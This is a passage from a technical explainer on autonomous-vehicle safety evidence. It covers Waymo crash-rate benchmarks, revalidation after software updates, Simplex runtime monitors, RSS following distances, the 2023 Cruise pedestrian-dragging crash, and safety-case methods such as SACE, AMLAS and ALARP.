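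Waymo avoids the problem by concentrating on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which people report more reliably. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people do not report. The two approaches give surprisingly different pictures of the same cities:

| Injury crashes per million miles | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
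|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, according to Waymo | 6.71 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Reduction, according to Waymo | 90% | 71% | 65% |
| Reduction, according to Teoh and colleagues | 76% | 81% | 77% |

San Francisco has the highest human crash rate in one benchmark and the lowest in the other. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 out of more than 5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which in San Francisco are dense streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The benchmarks also cover different periods. Both methods show a large reduction in all of these cities, but the exact percentage for a single city is not very reliable.

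Quartz (2026) describes the human benchmark as drivers on identical routes over the same period, which overstates how closely the benchmark matches Waymo's driving. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data is too coarse, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The lack of adjustment may bias the comparison against Waymo, since 41 percent of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes.

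Another bias favours Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues give this as one reason for the low injury rate. They add that having fewer people in the cars may be a real benefit to the public, unless empty taxis add traffic.

Critics also question the comparison with an average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the finding applies only to "a limited scale". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what they change on today's roads. It has also compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot calculate a crash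 rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover.

A few hundred million miles are enough to compare Waymo's rates of common outcomes with those of American drivers, even though Americans drive trillions of miles. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of events in the smaller group, and Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, against about 1,024 expected, are more than sufficient.

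#### Deaths and serious injuries

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, so a fleet with the human rate would expect about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Such a fleet would have none about a third of the time, so finding none is very weak evidence of a rate below the human one.

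At 271.3 million miles the expected number is about six, and a fleet with the human rate would have less than a 2 percent chance of one or none. A comparison of deaths is therefore becoming possible, but Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Its cars have been in at least one fatal crash, described in *Data*, a newspaper article on the company's record in Phoenix. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, which drove off. The human figures include every vehicle involved regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this crash, even though few people would blame the Waymo.

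The result could also depend on the benchmark. The IIHS areas include faster roads than Waymo mostly uses, and crashes on faster roads are more often fatal. At RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have at most one death over this distance about 21 percent of the time, too often for such a result to show a difference from human drivers. RAND's rate counts deaths, while the IIHS figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so the two are not interchangeable. The death data do not yet support a firm conclusion in either direction.

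Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance variation in so small a count, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. The main caution is that a few crashes could be missing, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

### After an update or a move

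A fleet's accident record is an average over every version of its software and every city it has driven in. Retraining the pedestrian detector produces a new system, and someone has to decide how much of the old record still applies to it.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this question by adding one input, the confidence that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million death-free miles it needed. The new version then needs the following:

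| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met the engineering goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If the team has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, it should use that too.

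A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the requirement, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. The method allows for the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not, which no amount of driving with the old version can rule out.

A large fleet can at least gather new evidence quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need less than four weeks to drive about 14 million miles. If a new version had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, Waymo could show that it has them less often than human drivers. The same test for fatal crashes, using the IIHS rate, takes about 136 million miles, or eight months. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, no single version will drive enough miles to support a claim about fatal crashes. Each new version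 would also be on public roads while Waymo collected the evidence.

The same problem recurs when a company enters a new city with fewer cars. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in 555,000 miles, a rate 3 percent above the human one, but two crashes are far too few to support a conclusion. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026 and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. In Atlanta, the company reported no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles, a distance over which a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of the same result. The reductions in airbag-deployment and injury crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant, so they are much better evidence that performance carried over to the new city.

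Success in five cities makes success in a sixth more likely, but none of the cities in Waymo's earlier data gets much snow, so their records provide little evidence about how its cars would perform in a northern winter. The benchmarks also exclude freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although the federal data contained no such incidents in Phoenix. The company had to act on other evidence, because the problem would have shown up in the crash rate only after crashes had happened.

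## Limiting harm by design and during operation

Waymo's freeway pause limited harm before the company had fixed the software, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot crash at a freeway construction site, even if its perception handles such sites badly. Whenever engineers cannot prove a learned component correct, they similarly restrict what the machine can do, or where it can do it, so that the component's mistakes are less likely to hurt anyone.

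### Limits built into the design

Lower speed helps in several ways at once. It shortens the stopping distance, as it did for the delivery drone approaching a tree. In general, that distance is

*vt + v² / (2b)*

where *v* is its speed, *t* its response time and *b* its braking. Suppose a vehicle detects obstacles up to 40 metres away, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². It can stop in time from 16 m/s (about 36 mph). At 8 m/s it needs only 12 metres. The detector then has another 28 metres, or three and a half seconds, to find a person it missed at first. If the vehicle still hits someone at 8 m/s, the impact has a quarter of the energy.

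Keeping people out removes the need to detect them, which is why it lowered the depot's ratings so much. The safety claim then depends on the fence. Somebody may prop a gate open, so engineers often add an interlock, a switch that stops every vehicle when the gate opens. They can test a switch far more thoroughly than a neural network. For a drone, the fence may be a software boundary, and the drone must start braking well before it reaches it.

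These limits make the machine slower or less useful. An alternative is to let the complex software operate freely until it is about to cause a hazard, and then have a simpler controller take over.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

This arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified complex controller, a verified backup, a monitor that watches for imminent violations of the safety limits, and decision logic that chooses which controller's command reaches the machine. The paper's example is Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup performs one predefined manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. ASTM F3269, a standard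 practice for aircraft systems with complex functions, follows the same pattern under the name *runtime assurance*.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule for switching between a complex controller and a backup. At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the *safe set*, the system executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the backup's command.

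The safe set has to exclude states from which an accident is already unavoidable. Suppose a drone flies towards its boundary at 10 m/s, its backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. A state is safe only if the drone has at least *v² / (2 × 5)* metres left. With 11.2 metres to go, the monitor would treat two possible commands differently:

| Command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
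|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10.0 m/s | 10.2 m | 10.0 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.3 m/s | 10.2 m | 10.6 m | Backup brakes |

A monitor that only checked whether the drone was still inside the boundary would keep allowing both commands until the drone could no longer stop before crossing it.

The proof of safety is short. The drone starts in the safe set, and every command that the monitor allows leads to another state in the set. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over from a state in which engineers have verified that it can stop in time. Nothing in this argument depends on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so a team can retrain that controller without redoing the proof. The argument does depend on several other things:

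| What must be true | How it could fail on the drone |
|---|---|
| The system starts in the safe set | A supervisor switches the monitor on when the drone is already too close to stop |
| Measurements of position and speed are accurate | The GPS position is 5 metres out |
| The model of the machine is accurate | A tailwind cuts braking to 3 m/s², so the drone needs 16.7 metres instead of 10 |
| The monitor and the switch act in time | A busy processor skips ten checks, during which the drone flies 10 metres |
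| The fault leaves the backup working | A dead motor disables both controllers |
| The safe set accounts for every relevant hazard | There is a tree inside the boundary |

Engineers can cover some of these failures with margins, for instance by assuming weaker braking and adding 5 metres for GPS error. The second condition is much harder to meet when the hazard is a collision with a person. The drone can measure its distance from a fixed boundary with simple instruments, but a car has to detect pedestrians, often with a learned component. A monitor that uses the same detector as the complex controller will miss the same people. Unless the monitor has its own sensing, Simplex therefore gives poor protection against a wrong world model, though it protects well against bad decisions.

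A monitor can also be too cautious. If it never lets the drone take off, the drone is safe but useless. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes earlier robot monitors that classify states as safe, warning or catastrophic. Machin and colleagues generated rules for such monitors automatically, looking for the fewest interventions that return the robot from any warning state to the nearest safe one. They required the rules to be permissive as well as safe, so that the robot could still do its job.

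Several other designs avoid an abrupt switch. Some filters adjust each command just enough to keep the system safe. Blending architectures mix the two controllers' commands, and reachability methods calculate every state the system could get into. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds drawbacks in all of them. The filters can *chatter*, or flip rapidly between commands, and must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Blending is hard to verify because control shifts gradually between the controllers. Reachability calculations are slow, and their overestimates build up. The paper proposes its own Simplex design, which could bias the comparison, but its case for Simplex is limited to systems with little computing power and tight deadlines.

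The backup does not always have to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design in which the software accepts a new command only if it has also checked a complete escape plan that could follow that command. If no new plan passes, the system carries out the last one that did. In a case study with simulated F-16 aircraft, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands. With this design, the guarantee depends on the model that the software uses to check the plans.

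Most of this work concerns immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a command can pose no immediate danger and still make the mission impossible, for example by using up the remaining budget before the last checkpoint. For a delivery drone, that budget might be its battery charge, so a mission failure could become a safety problem.

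### A proof about following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), proposed by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines something like a safe set for traffic. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the car in front, and others cover sideways distances, right of way and limited visibility.

The rule assumes the worst behaviour it considers reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only at a rate it can guarantee. The safe distance is

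*d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *b* is its guaranteed braking, and *B* is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

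Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car guarantees 4 m/s², then

*d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres*

If the rear car's guaranteed braking rate is 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the required distance to about 22 metres. As long as the assumed values hold, the rear car cannot hit the front car if it keeps the required distance and brakes at the guaranteed rate as soon as the gap becomes too small.

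Somebody has to choose those values, and assuming that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4 nearly halves the distance, from 40 metres to 22 at a speed of 20 m/s. A 40-metre gap is two seconds long, and other drivers will often cut into it. A 22-metre gap is about 1.1 seconds long and fits ordinary traffic better, so a company has a reason to assume strong brakes. If it assumes 6 m/s² but the rear car achieves only 4 on a wet road, while the front car still brakes at 8, then in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 12 m/s (27 mph), even though it kept the prescribed distance until the front car braked.

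The formula also depends on accurate speeds. If the car in front is stationary, the safe distance with 4 m/s² braking is 65 metres. If the perception software estimated that car's speed as 20 m/s, the rear car would keep a distance of only 40 metres. If the software doesn't detect the car, the system can't calculate a safe distance from it.

Gleirscher notes that the RSS model assumes a proper response from all relevant road users, and that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated the probability of sensing mistakes separately, for a design with three redundant sensor systems. The accuracy of such a calculation depends on how it treats correlated sensor errors. RSS is still useful because it replaces an argument about what counts as careful driving with quantities that engineers can measure, such as braking performance on a wet road. But most of the remaining risk comes from assumed values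 being wrong, and the mathematics does not cover how often that happens.

### Estimating risk while the system runs

A fixed safety margin has to suit the worst conditions the designers expect. A system that could estimate its own risk from moment to moment could slow down only when conditions deteriorate. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for estimating risk in this way.

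The method starts from a *bow-tie diagram*, with threats on the left, the *top event* in the middle and consequences on the right. Threats are ordinary events that could lead to trouble, and the top event is the loss of control over the hazard. Barriers sit between these stages. For a simulated car, the two threats were a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The top event was approaching either of them at an unsafe speed, and the consequence was a collision. The first barrier was the car's learned controller, which should slow the car in time, and the second was a radar-based emergency brake.

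Each barrier has a probability of working that depends on the current conditions: known faults, the weather, and the output of monitors that check the camera images. The collision rate is then

*rate of threats × chance that the controller fails × chance that the emergency brake fails*

added up over the threats. These invented figures show how it responds to a change in conditions:

| Conditions | Threats per minute | Controller works | Emergency brake works | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision within a minute |
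|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 90% | 80% | 0.04 | 4% |
| Glare and heavy rain | 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 33% |

If the estimate passes a threshold, the system can carry out a contingency plan, such as stopping the car.

Hartsell and colleagues obtained the probabilities from simulations in which only one threat could occur. They ran 300 scenarios for the controller's response to vehicles. They estimated the chance of failure under each condition by dividing the number of failures plus one by the number of runs plus two, as in BMW's sensor example. The controller's success depended on seven monitor outputs: one for blur and one for blockage on each of three cameras, and one for images unlike the training data. They estimated the effect of each output separately and combined the effects as if the outputs were independent, which takes far fewer simulations than testing every combination.

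The framework also assumes that the barriers fail independently. This is less serious than in an ordinary fault tree, because the calculation can include shared causes that the system observes, such as rain that lowers both barriers' probabilities of success. A shared cause that the system does not observe, such as a parked van hiding a pedestrian from both camera and radar, still makes the risk estimate too low.

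The researchers tested ReSonAte on 608 simulated runs in 46 scenes with varied weather and camera faults. Estimated and actual collisions rose together, although the estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision per minute. Compared with a single fixed rate for all runs, ReSonAte's changing estimate improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the outcomes, from −740.7 to −709.8. Hartsell and colleagues call the difference a "likelihood ratio of 30.9", but it is the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio is about 26 trillion over all 608 runs, which is an average improvement in likelihood of only about 5 percent per run. The comparison did not disadvantage the fixed rate, because the researchers calculated it from the same runs it had to predict.

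The simulated car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, so random simulations produced plenty of failures. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to sample dangerous conditions deliberately for a car good enough to sell, as in importance sampling.

Speed is another obstacle. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it needs lengthened each processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. Hartsell and colleagues write that such systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels about 4 metres further during the longer cycle, so the monitors could delay braking.

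They also tried the framework on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60 percent, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. The estimate fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. They had not yet compared these estimates with actual collisions.

ReSonAte updates its estimate of current conditions but not the probabilities attached to them, so a fleet's operating experience would not improve its risk estimates. Hartsell and colleagues listed updating the probabilities as future work, along with adding margins of error, severity estimates and forecasts, and using the risk estimate to switch controllers. In 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* approached controller switching by building on the Simplex architecture. The system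 has several candidate controllers and constructs their safe regions during operation according to the context. This addresses one weakness of a fixed safe set, which must be calculated for either the worst wind or a wind that may be exceeded.

### Leaving the operating domain

Changing conditions can take a vehicle out of its operational design domain. If fog cuts the detection range in the earlier example from 40 metres to 20, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time falls from 16 m/s to about 11. Slowing down may be enough, but if the fog thickens further, the vehicle has to end the trip and seek a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop at the roadside.

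The vehicle first has to detect that conditions have changed, and a camera may give no indication that it is missing distant objects in fog. The fallback must then work in conditions that the rest of the system was not designed for. A pull-over that needs clear lane markings is of little use if the vehicle is stopping because snow has covered them.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that achieves the lowest available risk. The document also disclaims any safety scope. Stopping in a motorway lane, on tram tracks or on the hard shoulder could therefore all meet the definition. The suitable fallback also depends on the vehicle, since a drone has to land and an underwater vehicle may have to surface. The choice of fallback therefore needs a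 hazard analysis like any other function.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) offers such an analysis for cases in which stopping is not enough. It combines HARA, STPA and a *state machine*, a diagram of the modes a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. HARA supplies the hazards, and STPA supplies the unsafe control actions, such as swerving too late or when nothing is in the way. The state machine adds the order of events, and each transition in it can be tested. The car moves from normal driving to evaluating a hazard and then, if the risk is high, to an emergency manoeuvre. From there it either recovers or moves to a failure state and then a post-incident response, such as switching on the hazard lights and calling for help.

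The test case was a truck blocking a T-junction. On a dry road, simulated across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision, the results were:

| | Braking only | Braking or steering |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% |
| Mean impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.0 to 9.3 km/h |

When a collision was 0.7 seconds away or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27 percent of cases. Only 1.9 percent of the combinations led to a collision that could not be avoided but could be made less severe, so at this junction the car nearly always either avoided the truck or hit it hard.

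The comparison may overstate the advantage of steering over braking. By the paper's formula, a car at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop in time if it has about 0.85 seconds, and some simulated cases at such speeds must have allowed more. Yet Arab and colleagues report that braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h, which suggests that the simulated car did not brake as hard as it could. They also assume that perception works, and their claim of 100 percent coverage applies only to the hazards and conditions they listed. The paper was under review at a journal.

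This state machine has a single state for everything after a collision. The outcome of a 2023 crash in San Francisco depended on what a car did in that state.

### A pull-over that made a crash worse

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. The robotaxi was empty. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, which a woman had begun to cross against the signal. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from a technical report that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

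| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
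| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. It eventually braked for an unidentified "occupied space", which the designers had designed it to treat as a possible person. With braking of 8 m/s², the car could have stopped short of her if it had begun braking within about 0.3 seconds of her entering the lane, but it took about half a second just to send the command.

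The robotaxi's part in the crash resembles other perception failures until the dragging, which came from a safety function. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), after a collision the software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, it classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Exponent found three errors behind this decision, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

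According to Exponent, no component had failed. In STPA terms, "pull over" was an unsafe control action in that context, and the loss scenario was that the process model did not include the woman. In Simplex terms, the fallback was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software that determined this had just lost track of her. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

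A much simpler check limited the harm. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software did not identify the cause, but it had a rule to stop the car when the wheels slipped. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

A human could not have intervened in time, because the robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre but did not wait for an answer. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that a car should not move after a possible collision with a pedestrian until a remote operator confirms that it is safe. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the city had complained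 about robotaxis blocking traffic, although the only reason given in the investigators' published report is reaching a minimal risk condition. A stopped car may block an ambulance, but this usually does less harm than dragging someone, so a car that may have hit a person should stay still by default.

The technical findings warrant some caution. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Cruise's recall report also places the woman on the ground in front of the car and limits the defect to pedestrians "positioned low on the ground", but Koopman finds evidence that she was at least partly on the bonnet at first. If so, the software could misjudge a wider range of collisions than the recall report describes.

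Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per 100 million miles. If the two measures are comparable, this defect alone could add about 5 to 50 percent of the human rate. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this crash, and recalled all 950 copies of the driverless version.

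In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The staff at those briefings played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless cars elsewhere two days later, after it had estimated how often such a crash could recur. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries.

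## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It should give officials something they can check, whereas those Cruise briefed after the San Francisco crash depended largely on what the company chose to tell them.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Teams build a safety case by dividing a broad claim, such as "the vans do not hit people", into narrower claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. They also explain why the narrower claims together are enough to support the broad one. They often draw the result as a tree in *goal structuring notation*, a standard set of symbols for claims, context and evidence.

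Suppose the parcel depot limits its vans to 6 m/s (13 mph). A van's sensors reach 10 metres, and its camera takes ten frames a second. The van needs 0.4 seconds to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². One branch of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The van does not hit people on foot | The three claims below |
| In fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000, the detector misses a person within 10 metres for more than five frames in a row | 3,000 recorded encounters without such a miss |
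| Once the van detects a person, it stops within 7 metres | Brake tests on wet concrete |
| Nobody can step into the van's path from a hidden spot less than 10 metres ahead | A survey of the yard, and barriers at blind corners |

The argument connecting these claims is a short calculation. The van travels 3 metres during five missed frames, 2.4 metres while it responds and 4.5 metres while it brakes. That totals 9.9 metres, so it stops just short of a person who comes into view at 10 metres.

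A team should also say what evidence would defeat its claims. Suppose it made all 3,000 recordings in summer. In December, it compares the van's logs with the building's cameras and finds two long misses in 200 encounters at dusk. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more would be under 2 percent. The claim about the detector no longer holds at dusk, and neither does the broad claim that depends on it, even though the summer recordings are sound. Until the team has new evidence, the depot could stop its vans at dusk or slow them to 4 m/s. At that speed, a van can still stop in time if the detector misses 16 frames in a row.

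### SACE: a case for the whole system

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York build safety cases with two linked procedures. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and AMLAS covers each learned component. SACE has eight phases:

| Phase | What the team has to show | Example from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | It has described the conditions of use correctly | The description includes night shifts |
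| 2. Hazardous scenarios | It has considered enough of them | A worker crouches between two vans |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The planned behaviour covers normal use, difficult conditions and failures | Vans slow down in rain and stop if they lose the radio link |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements achieve that behaviour | Stop for anyone in the van's path |
| 5. Design | Each part meets its share of the requirements | The detector, planner and brakes each get a share |
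| 6. Hazardous failures | Faults and wrong classifications do not make the system unsafe | The detector takes a crouching worker for a tyre |
| 7. Operation out of context | The system stays safe outside its intended conditions | A power cut leaves the yard dark |
| 8. Verification | Tests and simulations confirm the claims | Trials with dummies |

The team works down from the concept in the first five phases, then up from failures in phase 6, which may force it to revise the operating concept. It repeats the phases as the design changes, and has to start again from the context if it reuses the machine elsewhere. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically identical in a care home and a factory but has different hazards in each.

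Each phase ends with a template argument that the team fills in with its own documents. The template for phase 1 includes the claim that the team has identified the relevant operating scenarios "completely and correctly". Including the claim makes it hard to forget, but no team can show that it is true for an open environment. A more defensible claim would state how the team searched for scenarios and how often it still finds new ones.

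### AMLAS: from a system requirement to data

McDermid and colleagues designed the six phases of AMLAS to fit the usual steps of machine-learning development. For the depot's pedestrian detector, the phases might go as follows.

In the first phase, the team defines what the detector does in the van and where. In the second, the team turns "stop for anyone in the van's path" into requirements that a neural network can meet or fail. One is a performance requirement, the limit of five missed frames. Another is a robustness requirement that the limit also hold at dusk, in rain, and for people who are crouching or partly hidden.

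The detector's performance requirement depends on the rest of the van. At 7 m/s (16 mph), responding and braking take 8.9 metres, which leaves room for only one missed frame. A site manager who raises the speed limit by 1 m/s therefore makes the requirement far stricter, even though the detector is unchanged.

The third phase concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images are taken from the same height as the van's cameras. A complete set includes crouching workers, and an accurate one labels them as people. A balanced set has enough examples of the rarer cases. To show the 1 in 1,000 rate separately for standing, walking and crouching people, by day and at dusk, the team needs 3,000 encounters without a long miss for each of the six combinations, or 18,000 in total.

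In the fourth phase, the team trains the model and can adjust the training to penalise missing a nearby person more than a false alarm. In the fifth, it tests the model on realistic but difficult data that the developers did not use. In the sixth, it checks that the results still hold on the van's own hardware. A detector that processes ten frames a second on a workstation might process only six on the van's computer. The van would then travel 5 metres instead of 3 during five missed frames, and would need 11.9 metres to stop.

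People have used AMLAS more widely than SACE. McDermid and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires, a decision aid for treating sepsis, and an independent team's pedestrian emergency braking system.

Neither procedure specifies where a figure such as 1 in 1,000 should come from. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed", and find that general standards and guidelines also fall short of objective criteria. They say the manuals and worked examples help teams interpret the approach, but this still leaves teams a lot of freedom. If people cross in front of the depot's vans 200 times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows one long miss every five days on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on what else would prevent a collision and how many collisions the depot is prepared to accept.

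### Which techniques supply the evidence

Ellis and colleagues mapped the techniques that can produce evidence for a safety case to three stages of the engineering lifecycle:

| Stage | Purpose | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Make the system safer while building it | Estimates of the model's uncertainty, mathematical proofs, training that penalises dangerous errors more |
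| Acquisition | Help a buyer judge a finished system | Standards, automated searches for tests that the system fails |
| Sustainment | Keep the system safe in service | Runtime monitors, ways to recover from faults |

Based on the number of papers they cite, Ellis and colleagues conclude that researchers had focused on development and that buyers and operators needed more help. They left a case study to future work. They also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective the techniques are. Testers of ordinary software can at least measure what share of the code their tests run. Researchers tried an equivalent for neural networks, the share of neurons the tests activate, but later work found it inadequate.

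Case studies have since appeared, including the one on emergency braking. For systems in service, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a process for choosing what an automated vehicle should measure about its own performance. They assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox have such processes but know of none that is public. The admission about the level of evidence shows that the comparison problem remains largely open.

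### How safe is safe enough

The word "acceptably" in the definition of a safety case needs a criterion. Three are common, and the same vehicle can meet one and fail another.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra sensor costs £500 for each of 1,000 vans and cuts the expected deaths over the fleet's life from 0.3 to 0.1. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000 and the cost is £500,000. That difference is not grossly disproportionate, so the company should fit the sensor. At £10,000 a van, the cost would be 25 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably refuse. Under ALARP, companies have a continuing duty to look for improvements even when a system is already safer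 than people, but someone has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

Another criterion is that the system must be no worse than a careful human driver. Waymo made a comparison of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in the company's model. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

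The comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph at the start. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the girl had got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed in front of it. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school, and could then have avoided hitting her. Whether the human or the Waymo does better can therefore depend on when the comparison starts. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars should behave near schools at such times.

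The third criterion requires only that the system does better than average human driving overall. These invented figures for one city show how a system can pass while becoming more dangerous for one group:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 20 | −67% |
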